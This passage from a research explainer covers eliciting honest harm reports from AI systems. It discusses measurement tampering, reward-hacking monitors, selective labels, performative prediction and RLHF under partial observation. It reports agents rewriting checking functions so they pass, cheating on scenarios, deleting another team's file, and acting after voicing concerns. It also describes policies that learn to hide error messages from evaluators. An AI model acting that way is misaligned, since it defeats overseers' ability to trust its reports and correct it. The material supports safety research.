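The predictor may never work out whether a function is correct. To predict one test, it can look for a mistake in only the lines of code that the test uses. If it does this, it has no single internal variable that corresponds to "this function is correct", so methods such as exclusion fine-tuning have nothing to connect their output to. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the failure reflected a real weakness in their methods or an unrealistic dataset.

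### Later tests

All these results come from small models in 2023 that nobody had trained to tamper or to evade a detector. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) has since made some progress by training several classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. One classifier may learn to predict the measurements and another to predict whether the diamond is present. The method performed strongly at detecting measurement tampering, but a developer still needs a way to decide which classifier to rely on.

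Another approach is to examine why the measurements agree. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using data without tampering to find the normal reason a predictor forecasts that the diamond will be visible, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a wide range of detectors that look for unusual internal features. Some distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers thought high-stakes use would require further advances.

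Monitors that read a written record of an agent's actions have scored much better. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven datasets of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the intended task. They gave the records to six ordinary language models, the best of which had an overall AUROC of 0.962. Four of the models correctly classified 98–100% of the examples of reward tampering, such as an agent rewriting a puzzle's checking function so that it always passes.

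This kind of tampering is easy to see in the code. But the same four models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks in which an agent used tools over many steps, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. One of the two sources of those tasks is METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 records of 21 models doing software and research work. These records are far more realistic than the vault.

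For code, developers can use such a monitor to find suspicious episodes and withhold their labels. A monitor would help less with a robot whose record is a list of motor commands, because neither a person nor a language model could tell from the list that the arm was about to cover a sensor. Roger and colleagues intend their methods for cases like this, where only the predictor's internal features may reveal the tampering.

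### How often agents cheat now

Current agents cheat on the checks that people apply to them, although rates vary widely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

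If a developer's training tasks resembled these scenarios, an agent with a rate of 8% would cheat in about 80 of 1,000 episodes. Not all of those episodes would have false measurements, because Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. The deletion did free the space, so a check on free space would have been accurate but would have measured the wrong thing.

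User reports suggest that tampering in the strict sense is a small part of what agents do wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents. A language model classified 87 of them as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with a test. Successful tampering would rarely produce a complaint, however, because the user wouldn't notice it.

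AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor it used in cybersecurity tests may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. In such a case, the model represents what overseers need to know, and a reporter could in principle read it.

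Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. A developer who finds little tampering in a sample of episodes therefore can't assume that the labels will stay as reliable once other agents have seen a false result pass the check.

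### Whether more sensors help

Extra sensors make tampering harder and make failed attempts easier to notice. Suppose that a robot which tries to hide damage fools each sensor with a probability of 80%, independently of the others:

| Sensors | All fooled | Some fooled, so the readings disagree | None fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | Under 0.1% |
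| 10 | 11% | 89% | Under 0.1% |

With one sensor, four out of five tampering attempts produce a false label and no sign that anything is wrong. With ten sensors, about nine out of ten attempts produce contradictory readings, which give the developers a warning and a training example for the inconsistency probe.

The calculation holds only if the sensors are independent. If all ten send their readings through one computer, a plan that alters the computer's output falsifies all ten readings at once. The vault dataset includes an action of this kind, which replaces the entire vault with an imitation. A planner that searches for good readings will tend to find such a shared weakness, so ten sensors that share a connection may protect the labels no better than a single sensor.

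The sensors also have to measure the same thing for a disagreement between them to suggest tampering. If each room has one camera and a glass breaks in the kitchen, only the kitchen camera will report damage, even though nothing has been tampered with. Two cameras that both show the kitchen should both report it.

Even then, honest faults can outnumber tampering. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 episodes a robot tries to fool three sensors, and that in the other 980 each sensor has a 1% chance of a random error. The readings disagree in about 10 of the tampering episodes and 29 of the honest ones. Only a quarter of the inconsistent episodes then involve tampering, and a probe that learns from them may mostly learn to recognise faulty sensors. (Random faults that leave no trace in the latent state would do less harm, because the probe couldn't learn to predict them.)

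Training the agent can also eliminate examples of failed tampering. An agent rewarded only when all readings are good has an incentive to avoid tampering that fools only some sensors, so its episodes will increasingly show either real success or tampering that fools every sensor. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to replace these examples. People could tamper with some of the sensors, which is easier than fooling all of them. Or developers could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings and collect its failed attempts in an environment where tampering does little harm.

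You can't tell from inconsistent readings who interfered. If burglars try to disable the cameras and the AI system stops them, the predictor may represent an attempt at tampering even though the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to treat every such attempt as damage would then flag the plan that prevented the theft.

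## Outcome labels shaped by the system's own choices

If an overseer vetoes a plan, the plan has no outcome, so even a perfect sensor can't label it. Statisticians call the remaining labels *selective labels* because they exist only for cases in which a decision-maker let the outcome occur. The reporter's warnings can also change the outcomes of plans that go ahead.

### What a veto hides

Let Y be 1 if a plan causes damage, D be 1 if the robot carries it out, and X be what the reporter reads in the latent state. A planner needs P(Y | X), the probability of damage if the robot carries out the plan. Training on observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D=1), the probability of damage among plans that somebody allowed the robot to carry out.

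Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 similar plans for carrying trays of glasses. The overseer allows 800, and 16 of them cause damage. The overseer vetoes the other 200, of which 60 would have caused damage. The labels show a damage rate of 16/800, or 2%, but the true rate is

P(Y=1) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 7.6%.

The consequences depend on whether the latent state includes what the overseer noticed. If it omits, for example, a loose tray handle, the reporter learns to predict a 2% risk for all these plans. This is accurate as long as the same overseer keeps screening the plans. If the developers let the reporter replace the overseer, damage becomes nearly four times as common as the reporter predicts. If the latent state does show that the handle is loose, the reporter has no labels for trays with loose handles and has to extrapolate from trays with sound ones.

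False alarms are never corrected. Of the 200 vetoed plans, 140 would have done no damage, but no label records this. If a reporter wrongly flags every plan that involves plastic cups, the robot never carries one, so the developers never get a label that shows the mistake. But when the reporter misses a real danger, something breaks and the next training set includes the breakage.

The overseer thought all 800 labelled plans were safe, so the human simulator answers "no damage" for every one and makes 16 errors. The direct translator makes none if the world model predicts the breakages. These labels favour the direct translator, but they cover no safe plans that the overseer vetoed. If developers filled this gap by labelling every vetoed plan "damage", they would add 140 false labels that match the overseer's verdicts. Measured against the enlarged set, the direct translator would make 140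 errors and the human simulator still only 16.

### Bail decisions and child-welfare calls

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive test. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017.

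Bail is a standard example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants predicts reoffending only among people whom a judge considered safe to release.

The usual correction is inverse probability weighting. If cases of some kind have a one-in-four chance of getting a label, each labelled case of that kind counts four times. This works only if nothing outside the recorded data influences both the decision and the outcome, and every case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second condition rarely holds. For example, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, which would leave that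 group with no labelled cases to weight.

They address this using agreement among experts. They train one model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. Where this model gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting an outcome label, they use the experts' prediction as the label. They can use weighting for the remaining cases.

They tested this on calls concerning 47,305 children made to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome, removal of the child from the home within 730 days, is known only for investigated cases. In a partly simulated version of the data, the cases that workers confidently screened out really were low-risk. A model trained with the added labels learned this, but one trained only on observed outcomes did not. In the real data, the added labels made no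 difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that workers would predictably screen out.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended it to records in which only one expert judged each case. They estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions influence the predicted decision, and infer agreement only if the prediction doesn't depend on one or two experts. They warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that observed data alone usually can't reveal this.

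This is a serious limitation for a harm reporter. When every overseer vetoes plans that swing a knife past a child, developers can reasonably label those plans "damage" without trying one. But the same method would also label a noisy, harmless movement "damage" if every overseer vetoed it, which would train the reporter to repeat their mistake.

### Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Disagreement among overseers can also be informative, because a lenient overseer allows some plans that a strict one would veto. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an *instrumental variable*, a variable that affects whether a label exists but has no other connection to the outcome. Random assignment meets this condition if the decision-makers differ in how much they allow.

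Suppose a second, more lenient overseer in the tray example receives another 1,000 plans drawn at random from the same source. This overseer allows 950, including every kind of plan the first would allow, and 50 of those cause damage. The 50 vetoed plans could all have been harmless or all harmful, so the true rate of damage is between 5% and 10%. The first overseer's records alone give a range of 1.6% to 21.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that developers can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all decision-makers, which here gives 5% to 10%.

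Getting a single number requires a much stronger assumption. The formula is

P(Y=1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Z identifies the decision-maker and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two overseers, this is the extra damage under the lenient one divided by the extra plans allowed, (50 − 16)/(950 − 800), or 22.7%. That is far outside the range of 5% to 10%, so the assumption must be false here. It requires that the effect of the choice of overseer on whether a plan goes ahead be unrelated to the plan's risk. But the 150 extra plans were riskier than average, which is why the strict overseer vetoed them.

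Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayments, using the decisions of ten simulated bank officers to determine which outcomes to hide. Classifiers trained with the range tended to be more accurate than those trained with the single estimate, even when the stronger assumption held. The researchers suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate reliably.

### Bounds and what they assume

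More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of 1.6% to 21.6%. If the strict overseer screened a million plans, 200,000 outcomes would still be unknown. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) narrows the range by limiting how much the hidden cases may differ from the observed ones. The limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which the odds of damage, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of damage, may be higher or lower in hidden cases than in otherwise similar observed cases.

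In the tray example, Γ = 2 allows a damage rate of 1.0% to 3.9% among the vetoed plans, which gives 1.8% to 2.4% overall. The true rates are well above these ranges, because the overseer was good at spotting danger and the vetoed plans' odds of damage are 21 times those of the allowed plans. A better overseer requires a larger Γ, and its value can't be estimated from the labels.

| Method | Estimated damage rate (true rate 7.6%) | Assumption |
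|---|---|---|
| Use observed labels only | 2% | Vetoed plans are as safe as allowed ones |
| Label every veto "damage" | 21.6% | The overseer never vetoes a harmless plan |
| Allow any outcome for vetoed plans | 1.6–21.6% | None |
| Limit the odds, Γ = 2 | 1.8–2.4% | Vetoed plans have at most twice the odds of damage |
| Limit the odds, Γ = 21 | 1.6–7.6% | At most 21 times the odds |
| Two overseers, range | 5–10% | Random assignment of plans |
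| Two overseers, single estimate | 22.7% | The overseers' differences are unrelated to risk |

Mansouri developed these bounds for the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a harm reporter, this measure may matter more than average accuracy, because a few missed accidents can account for most of the loss.

Even a wide range can be enough to choose between two reporters. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that must be accurate for two groups of people and treat them similarly. To test whether a new algorithm is better than the current one, they fill in every missing label with the current algorithm's own decision. This is the worst case for the new algorithm, so if it still makes fewer errors, it would make fewer whatever the missing outcomes were. Their theorem requires some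 observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it does not cover plans that overseers always veto. They obtain exact answers only by also assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label exists is unrelated to the outcome.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A *performative effect* occurs when a prediction, or an action based on it, changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

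Let θ be a model's parameters, Q(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model, and ℓ the loss on one case. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from Q(θ).

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ* brings about:

θ* = argmin_θ E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from Q(θ*).

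Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore returns the same model.

Suppose a tray plan causes damage 30% of the time without a warning, and the robot slows down in proportion to the reported risk, r, which lowers the risk to 0.30 − 0.5r. A report of 30% reduces the damage rate to 15%. If the developers retrain the reporter on these outcomes, it reports 15% and the damage rate rises to 22.5%. With repeated retraining, the report and the damage rate both settle at 20%. This report is accurate for a robot that slows down in response to it, but understates the 30% risk at normal speed.

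Retraining may never settle if the system acts on a threshold. Suppose the robot slows down only when the reported risk exceeds 10%, and slowing down cuts the risk of damage from 30% to 1%. If the reporter gives 30%, the robot slows down and damage occurs 1% of the time, so the retrained reporter gives 1%. The robot then moves at normal speed, the damage rate returns to 30%, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well-behaved and a small change to the model changes the data only slightly. A planner that accepts or rejects plans at a threshold can violate the second condition.

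*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest performative risk. But minimising performative risk could make a harm reporter worse. In one version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, the forecast influences the coin. With suitable numbers, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable, which lowers the risk by more than the forecast's error raises it.

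A reporter trained in this way could likewise gain by making damage more predictable rather than less common. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs given that the forecast has been made. For yes-or-no outcomes, it develops scoring rules that make the incentive to deviate from honest forecasts arbitrarily small. Ordinary retraining on past outcomes doesn't reward exaggeration, because it treats those outcomes as fixed.

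Some performative effects disappear if developers attach each outcome to the right plan. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bank could predict default separately for each interest rate. Similarly, if a warning makes the planner replace a fast route with a slow one, developers should attach the outcome to the slow route's latent state. An effect remains if the warning changes something outside the recorded plan, such as how closely a person stands to the robot.

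### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A reporter can look accurate because its warnings cause the harm it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who would have benefited. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model still distinguishes well between patients who survive for six months and those who don't.

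The same thing can happen with a robot that carries 500 stacks of glasses and 500 boxes. Suppose its reporter warns about every stack and no boxes. The score in the last column measures how well the warnings separate damaged loads from undamaged ones (0.5 is chance).

| Response to a warning | Damaged stacks | Damaged boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 0.67 |
| Robot stops suddenly | 200 | 25 | 0.75 |
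| Robot slows down | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

Sudden stops topple the glasses, so warnings that trigger them cause 100 extra breakages, and the reporter's score rises. Warnings that make the system slow down instead prevent 75 breakages, but the score falls to chance because stacks are now as safe as boxes. A developer who judged the reporter by its score would keep the system that stops suddenly and switch off the one that slows down.

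Retraining on these outcomes makes the problem worse. In the new labels, 40% of stacks break after the sudden stops, so the reporter warns about stacks more confidently. With the slower handling, only 5% break, so the reporter may stop warning about them. The robot then returns to its normal speed, and the breakage rate rises again.

Whether a rising score indicates harm or benefit depends on who received the treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, if a treatment goes to high-risk cases and nobody received it before, a rising score indicates harm and a falling one indicates benefit. The reverse is true if everyone received it before. Their proofs cover a simple setting with two groups, a treatment that is either given or not, and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike.

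They also prove that a model can be calibrated both on the old data and after deployment only if acting on its predictions makes no difference to outcomes. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so damage follows 20% of the time when it predicts 20%. Acting on the predictions makes no difference if nobody's treatment changes, or if it changes only where the treatment has no effect. A calibrated reporter whose warnings prevent damage must therefore become miscalibrated when developers start to use it.

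An accuracy score cannot show whether a model helps. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of care-givers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. Developers could similarly switch on warnings for a random half of their robots and compare breakages between the two halves. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

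### Getting the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to carry out a random sample of the vetoed plans. If the robot in the tray example carries out one in ten of its 200 vetoed plans, it runs 20 and breaks something in about six. Each of these breakages counts ten times, so the estimated damage rate is (16 + 60)/1,000, or 7.6%. With only 20 trials, the number of breakages will often be from four to eight, which gives estimates from 5.6% to 9.6%.

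Zheng and colleagues carried out every grasp that their monitor would have aborted. This is reasonable when a mistake would only break a few glasses, but not when a plan might injure someone, and results from tests with glasses may not apply to people.

Developers can reduce the cost of testing by choosing which plans to test. Mansouri ranks cases with hidden outcomes by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it affects the loss estimate, divided by the cost of finding out. In an experiment on loans whose repayment outcomes were known but masked, using this ranking to recover about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random. The loan outcomes already existed, but a vetoed plan has no outcome until somebody carries it out.

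Simulation can supply outcomes for all 200 vetoed plans without breaking anything, but the simulator's errors end up in the labels. It is most useful for plans that are too dangerous to try for real. The developers can also run the 20 randomly chosen plans in the simulator and compare the results with the real outcomes. If the simulator predicts two breakages where the real trials produced six, they have reason to doubt its labels for the other 180.

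Retraining without any new outcomes can go badly wrong. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct a case in which every loan applicant would repay but the model rejects 90% of them. The model has only one parameter, so greater confidence in the accepted group lowers its score for the rejected group. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore moves the model as far as possible from the one that training on every applicant's outcome would produce, even though its predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

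Their alternative assumes a pessimistic outcome for each rejected applicant, within limits set by similar applicants whom earlier models accepted. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, it performed similarly to a model with every label. But developers must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. They can't learn this from accepted cases alone when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted, so in one experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

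Randomisation is useful for training only if developers record the probability of each decision. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a plan that was carried out was certain to go ahead and should count once, or had a 10% chance and should count ten times. The log also needs to include the reporter's answer. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records reveal the effect of a prediction on the outcome. If the same input always produces the same prediction, the records generally can't separate the prediction's effect from that of the input. For example, if every stack of glasses triggers a warning, nobody can tell whether the glasses broke because they were stacked or because the warning made the robot stop. Adding some randomness to the warnings solves this, and the paper also identifies conditions under which non-random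 predictions are enough.

Finally, developers can define the label for a fixed policy, such as "Would this plan cause damage if the robot carried it out at normal speed, with no warning and nobody stepping in?" *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts what would happen without the decision-support system is performatively stable. In the tray example, the correct answer stays at 30% however much the robot slows down in response, so training doesn't teach the system to stop giving warnings that work.

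Even with that definition, developers lack the data, because when the robot slows down or a supervisor takes over in time, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of the unobserved outcomes for patients after cardiac arrest. Developers could ask overseers for similar estimates for vetoed plans, but training on those labels would again reward the reporter for predicting what people believe.

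## Labels from human judgments of an episode

Developers show a person a video of the episode, sometimes with the list of actions, and ask a question such as "Did the robot damage anything?" The video may be a recording or the world model's prediction, so a person can label any plan, including a vetoed plan, which has no outcome. However, the label depends on what the person concludes from the video.

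### How a person arrives at a label

Suppose a robot puts a mug in a cupboard, and the door closes before the camera shows how the mug landed. The person has to estimate how likely it is that the mug broke. The label is

h(o, a) = 1 if P_human(damage | o, a) > ½, and 0 otherwise,

where P_human is the probability that the person gives to damage after seeing the observations o and the actions a. If the mug did break, the label might depend on the evidence like this:

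| What the person receives | Person's estimate of damage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 5% | 0 |
| Video with the sound of a crack | 90% | 1 |
| Silent video and a note that the gripper opened 30 cm above the shelf | 70% | 1 |
| Silent video and the same fact as a list of motor commands | 5% | 0 |

The mug is broken in every row, but the label depends on the evidence the person has and how well they can interpret it. If another mug lands safely but looks the same in the silent video, the person will give it the same label as the broken one.

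The human simulator computes this same function, so it matches the labels even when they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that simulating the human is, in a sense, the correct way to produce such labels. A predicted video adds another source of error, because it may show a safe landing that would not happen.

### Feedback from a person who sees only part of the episode

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what an AI system learns through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the person giving the feedback has incomplete evidence. In the version they analysed, a person compares pairs of episodes, and a training procedure infers from these choices how valuable each episode is. The procedure then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to produce episodes of high inferred value.

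Let s be the full sequence of states in an episode and G(s) its true value to the person. The person sees only the observations o and forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might explain them. The episode's expected value, as the person sees it, is

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. The person prefers the episode with observations o to the one with o′ with probability

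1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])),

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the episode that seems better. With β = 1 and a difference of 2 points, the person chooses the better-looking episode 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF assumes that the person judging an episode saw everything that happened in it. So if the same states always produce the same observations, it infers the episode's apparent value, G_obs(s) = V(o), rather than its true value, G(s). The resulting policy maximises the average apparent value, J_obs, rather than the average true value, J. Lang and colleagues show that the two averages would be equal if the person knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but they consider this unrealistic.

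The person can overestimate or underestimate an episode:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error, E⁺, and a higher apparent value, J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error, E⁻, but also a lower true value, J.

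Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Overjustification means giving up too much to provide the person with more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem compares a policy that maximizes true value with one that maximizes apparent value, where neither maximizes both. If each state always produces the same observation, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

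The reason is short. Since G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻ for every episode, the averages satisfy

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must be larger. This means that its average E⁺ is higher, its average E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

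The theorem is about policies, but it also applies to a planner that relies on a human simulator. Such a planner searches for plans that would look harmless to a person. If it passes over the best plan for one that looks better, the chosen plan either makes people overestimate how good it is or sacrifices something of value to reassure them. For example, a robot might hide a broken mug, or hold every mug up to the camera and sometimes drop one.

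### Hiding an error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The person judging the agent sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which the person dislikes, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5.

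If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA doesn't, the agent either stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A person who considers these equally likely gives this log a value of −2. An openly logged failure has a total of −4, so hiding the failure makes the episode look 2 points better when it is actually 1 point worse.

The table gives the average values for this person and for a more suspicious one, who believes that a silent log hides a failure 90% of the time:

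| After installing the drivers, the agent… | True value: CUDA works 50% of the time | Apparent value: 50% suspicion | True value: CUDA works 10% of the time | Apparent value: 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but training selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. Training would select honest logging only if the person's suspicion exceeded five-sixths.

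In the second case, CUDA is so unlikely to work that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious person would read a log with no CUDA output as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects the policy that tries CUDA and logs the errors, which is an example of overjustification. The installation fails nine times out of ten, but the logged errors show that the agent is hiding nothing. Telling labellers to be more suspicious can replace one bad policy with another.

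Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated person in both settings. All ten training runs in each produced the policy that the theory predicts. These are tiny environments with only a few possible episodes, and the simulated person follows the choice formula exactly. The researchers consider that formula optimistic and expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. (They also tested a procedure that corrects for the person's beliefs, which solved some of the cases.)

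An agent can benefit from a person's mistake without suppressing anything. In another example, the log shows no output when the agent successfully installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A person who is 90% sure that no output means success gives high ratings to an agent that skips the installation. Damage labels have a similar weakness, because people usually conclude that nothing broke when they see no sign of breakage.

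### Four attempts at better labels

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where that strategy would fail. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because they wanted a strategy that works whatever the AI system has learned.

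Developers could train the reporter only on episodes that people can label confidently. For example, they could let a weak AI system operate the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with a camera, but only in obvious ways, so people could still label its episodes correctly. The reporter might then also answer honestly about episodes that people can't follow. The counterexample is the ordinary human simulator, which fits these labels as well as the direct translator does. Training may produce the human simulator unless something else in the training favours the direct translator.

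One option is to let the operator label the plan, because a person who devises a trick knows more about it than someone who watches it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is working. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

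The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. It reasons as well as human concepts allow and misses tampering only when the world model misses it too. The direct translator would also be wrong in those cases, so it gains no advantage. Later, when a more capable system corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows, the direct translator reports the tampering and the imitator does not.

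This counterexample assumes that the reporter can do all that reasoning and that the AI system will eventually use knowledge that people lack. Operators' labels work well against the ordinary human simulator. For example, an operator could steer a robot by remote control, crack a mug and turn the crack towards the wall. Each such episode gives developers a disagreement case with a true label, without a simulated environment or a long wait.

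**Giving people AI assistance.** If people don't know enough about transistors, AI assistants could do the research and explain it to them. Several proposals aim to keep such assistants honest. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Other proposals divide a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The better-informed operator could then devise the transistor attack and label it correctly.

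In their counterexample, the world model gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. People and their assistants may not be able to acquire the same knowledge, in a form they understand, with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system could take much more computation to train.

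The goal is a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the original system, since developers might otherwise skip it. Within that budget, people may never learn everything the world model represents, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed person the budget can produce. A developer willing to spend several times as much would have less reason to worry about this counterexample.

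A method called *imitative generalization* would improve people's understanding of the world without the slow process of research. It searches possible changes to that understanding for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. An operator would adopt the new understanding, use it to run the SmartVault and label the results.

The model that best predicts the video may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Somebody who used it could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. We could run the code to predict what would happen, but we would still have to find out which parts of it correspond to the things we know.

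They think the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, perhaps after a few years of work. But they can't describe how people would recognise it for every possible model, so they don't count this as a solution. They also doubt that the mismatch will be as tidy as one between a model that describes the world in terms of atoms and people who think in terms of solid objects. They worry more that a network's internal workings might not correspond to anything people would recognise as concepts.

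### Whether less capable systems need a worst-case solution

Christiano and colleagues describe two versions of the view that these improvements may be good enough for the systems developers actually build. Some people expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly by default. Others expect the problem to arise only with superintelligent systems. They would train weaker systems on tasks that people can check piece by piece, then use those systems to help solve the rest of the problem.

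The reply is fairly convincing for a robot that handles crockery. A mug can break in only a limited number of ways, all involving ordinary physics. With slow-motion video, force readings from the gripper and an operator who knows what the robot was supposed to do, people could correctly label most of the episodes that would mislead a casual observer. The counterexamples about unknown physics and missing concepts would hardly matter.

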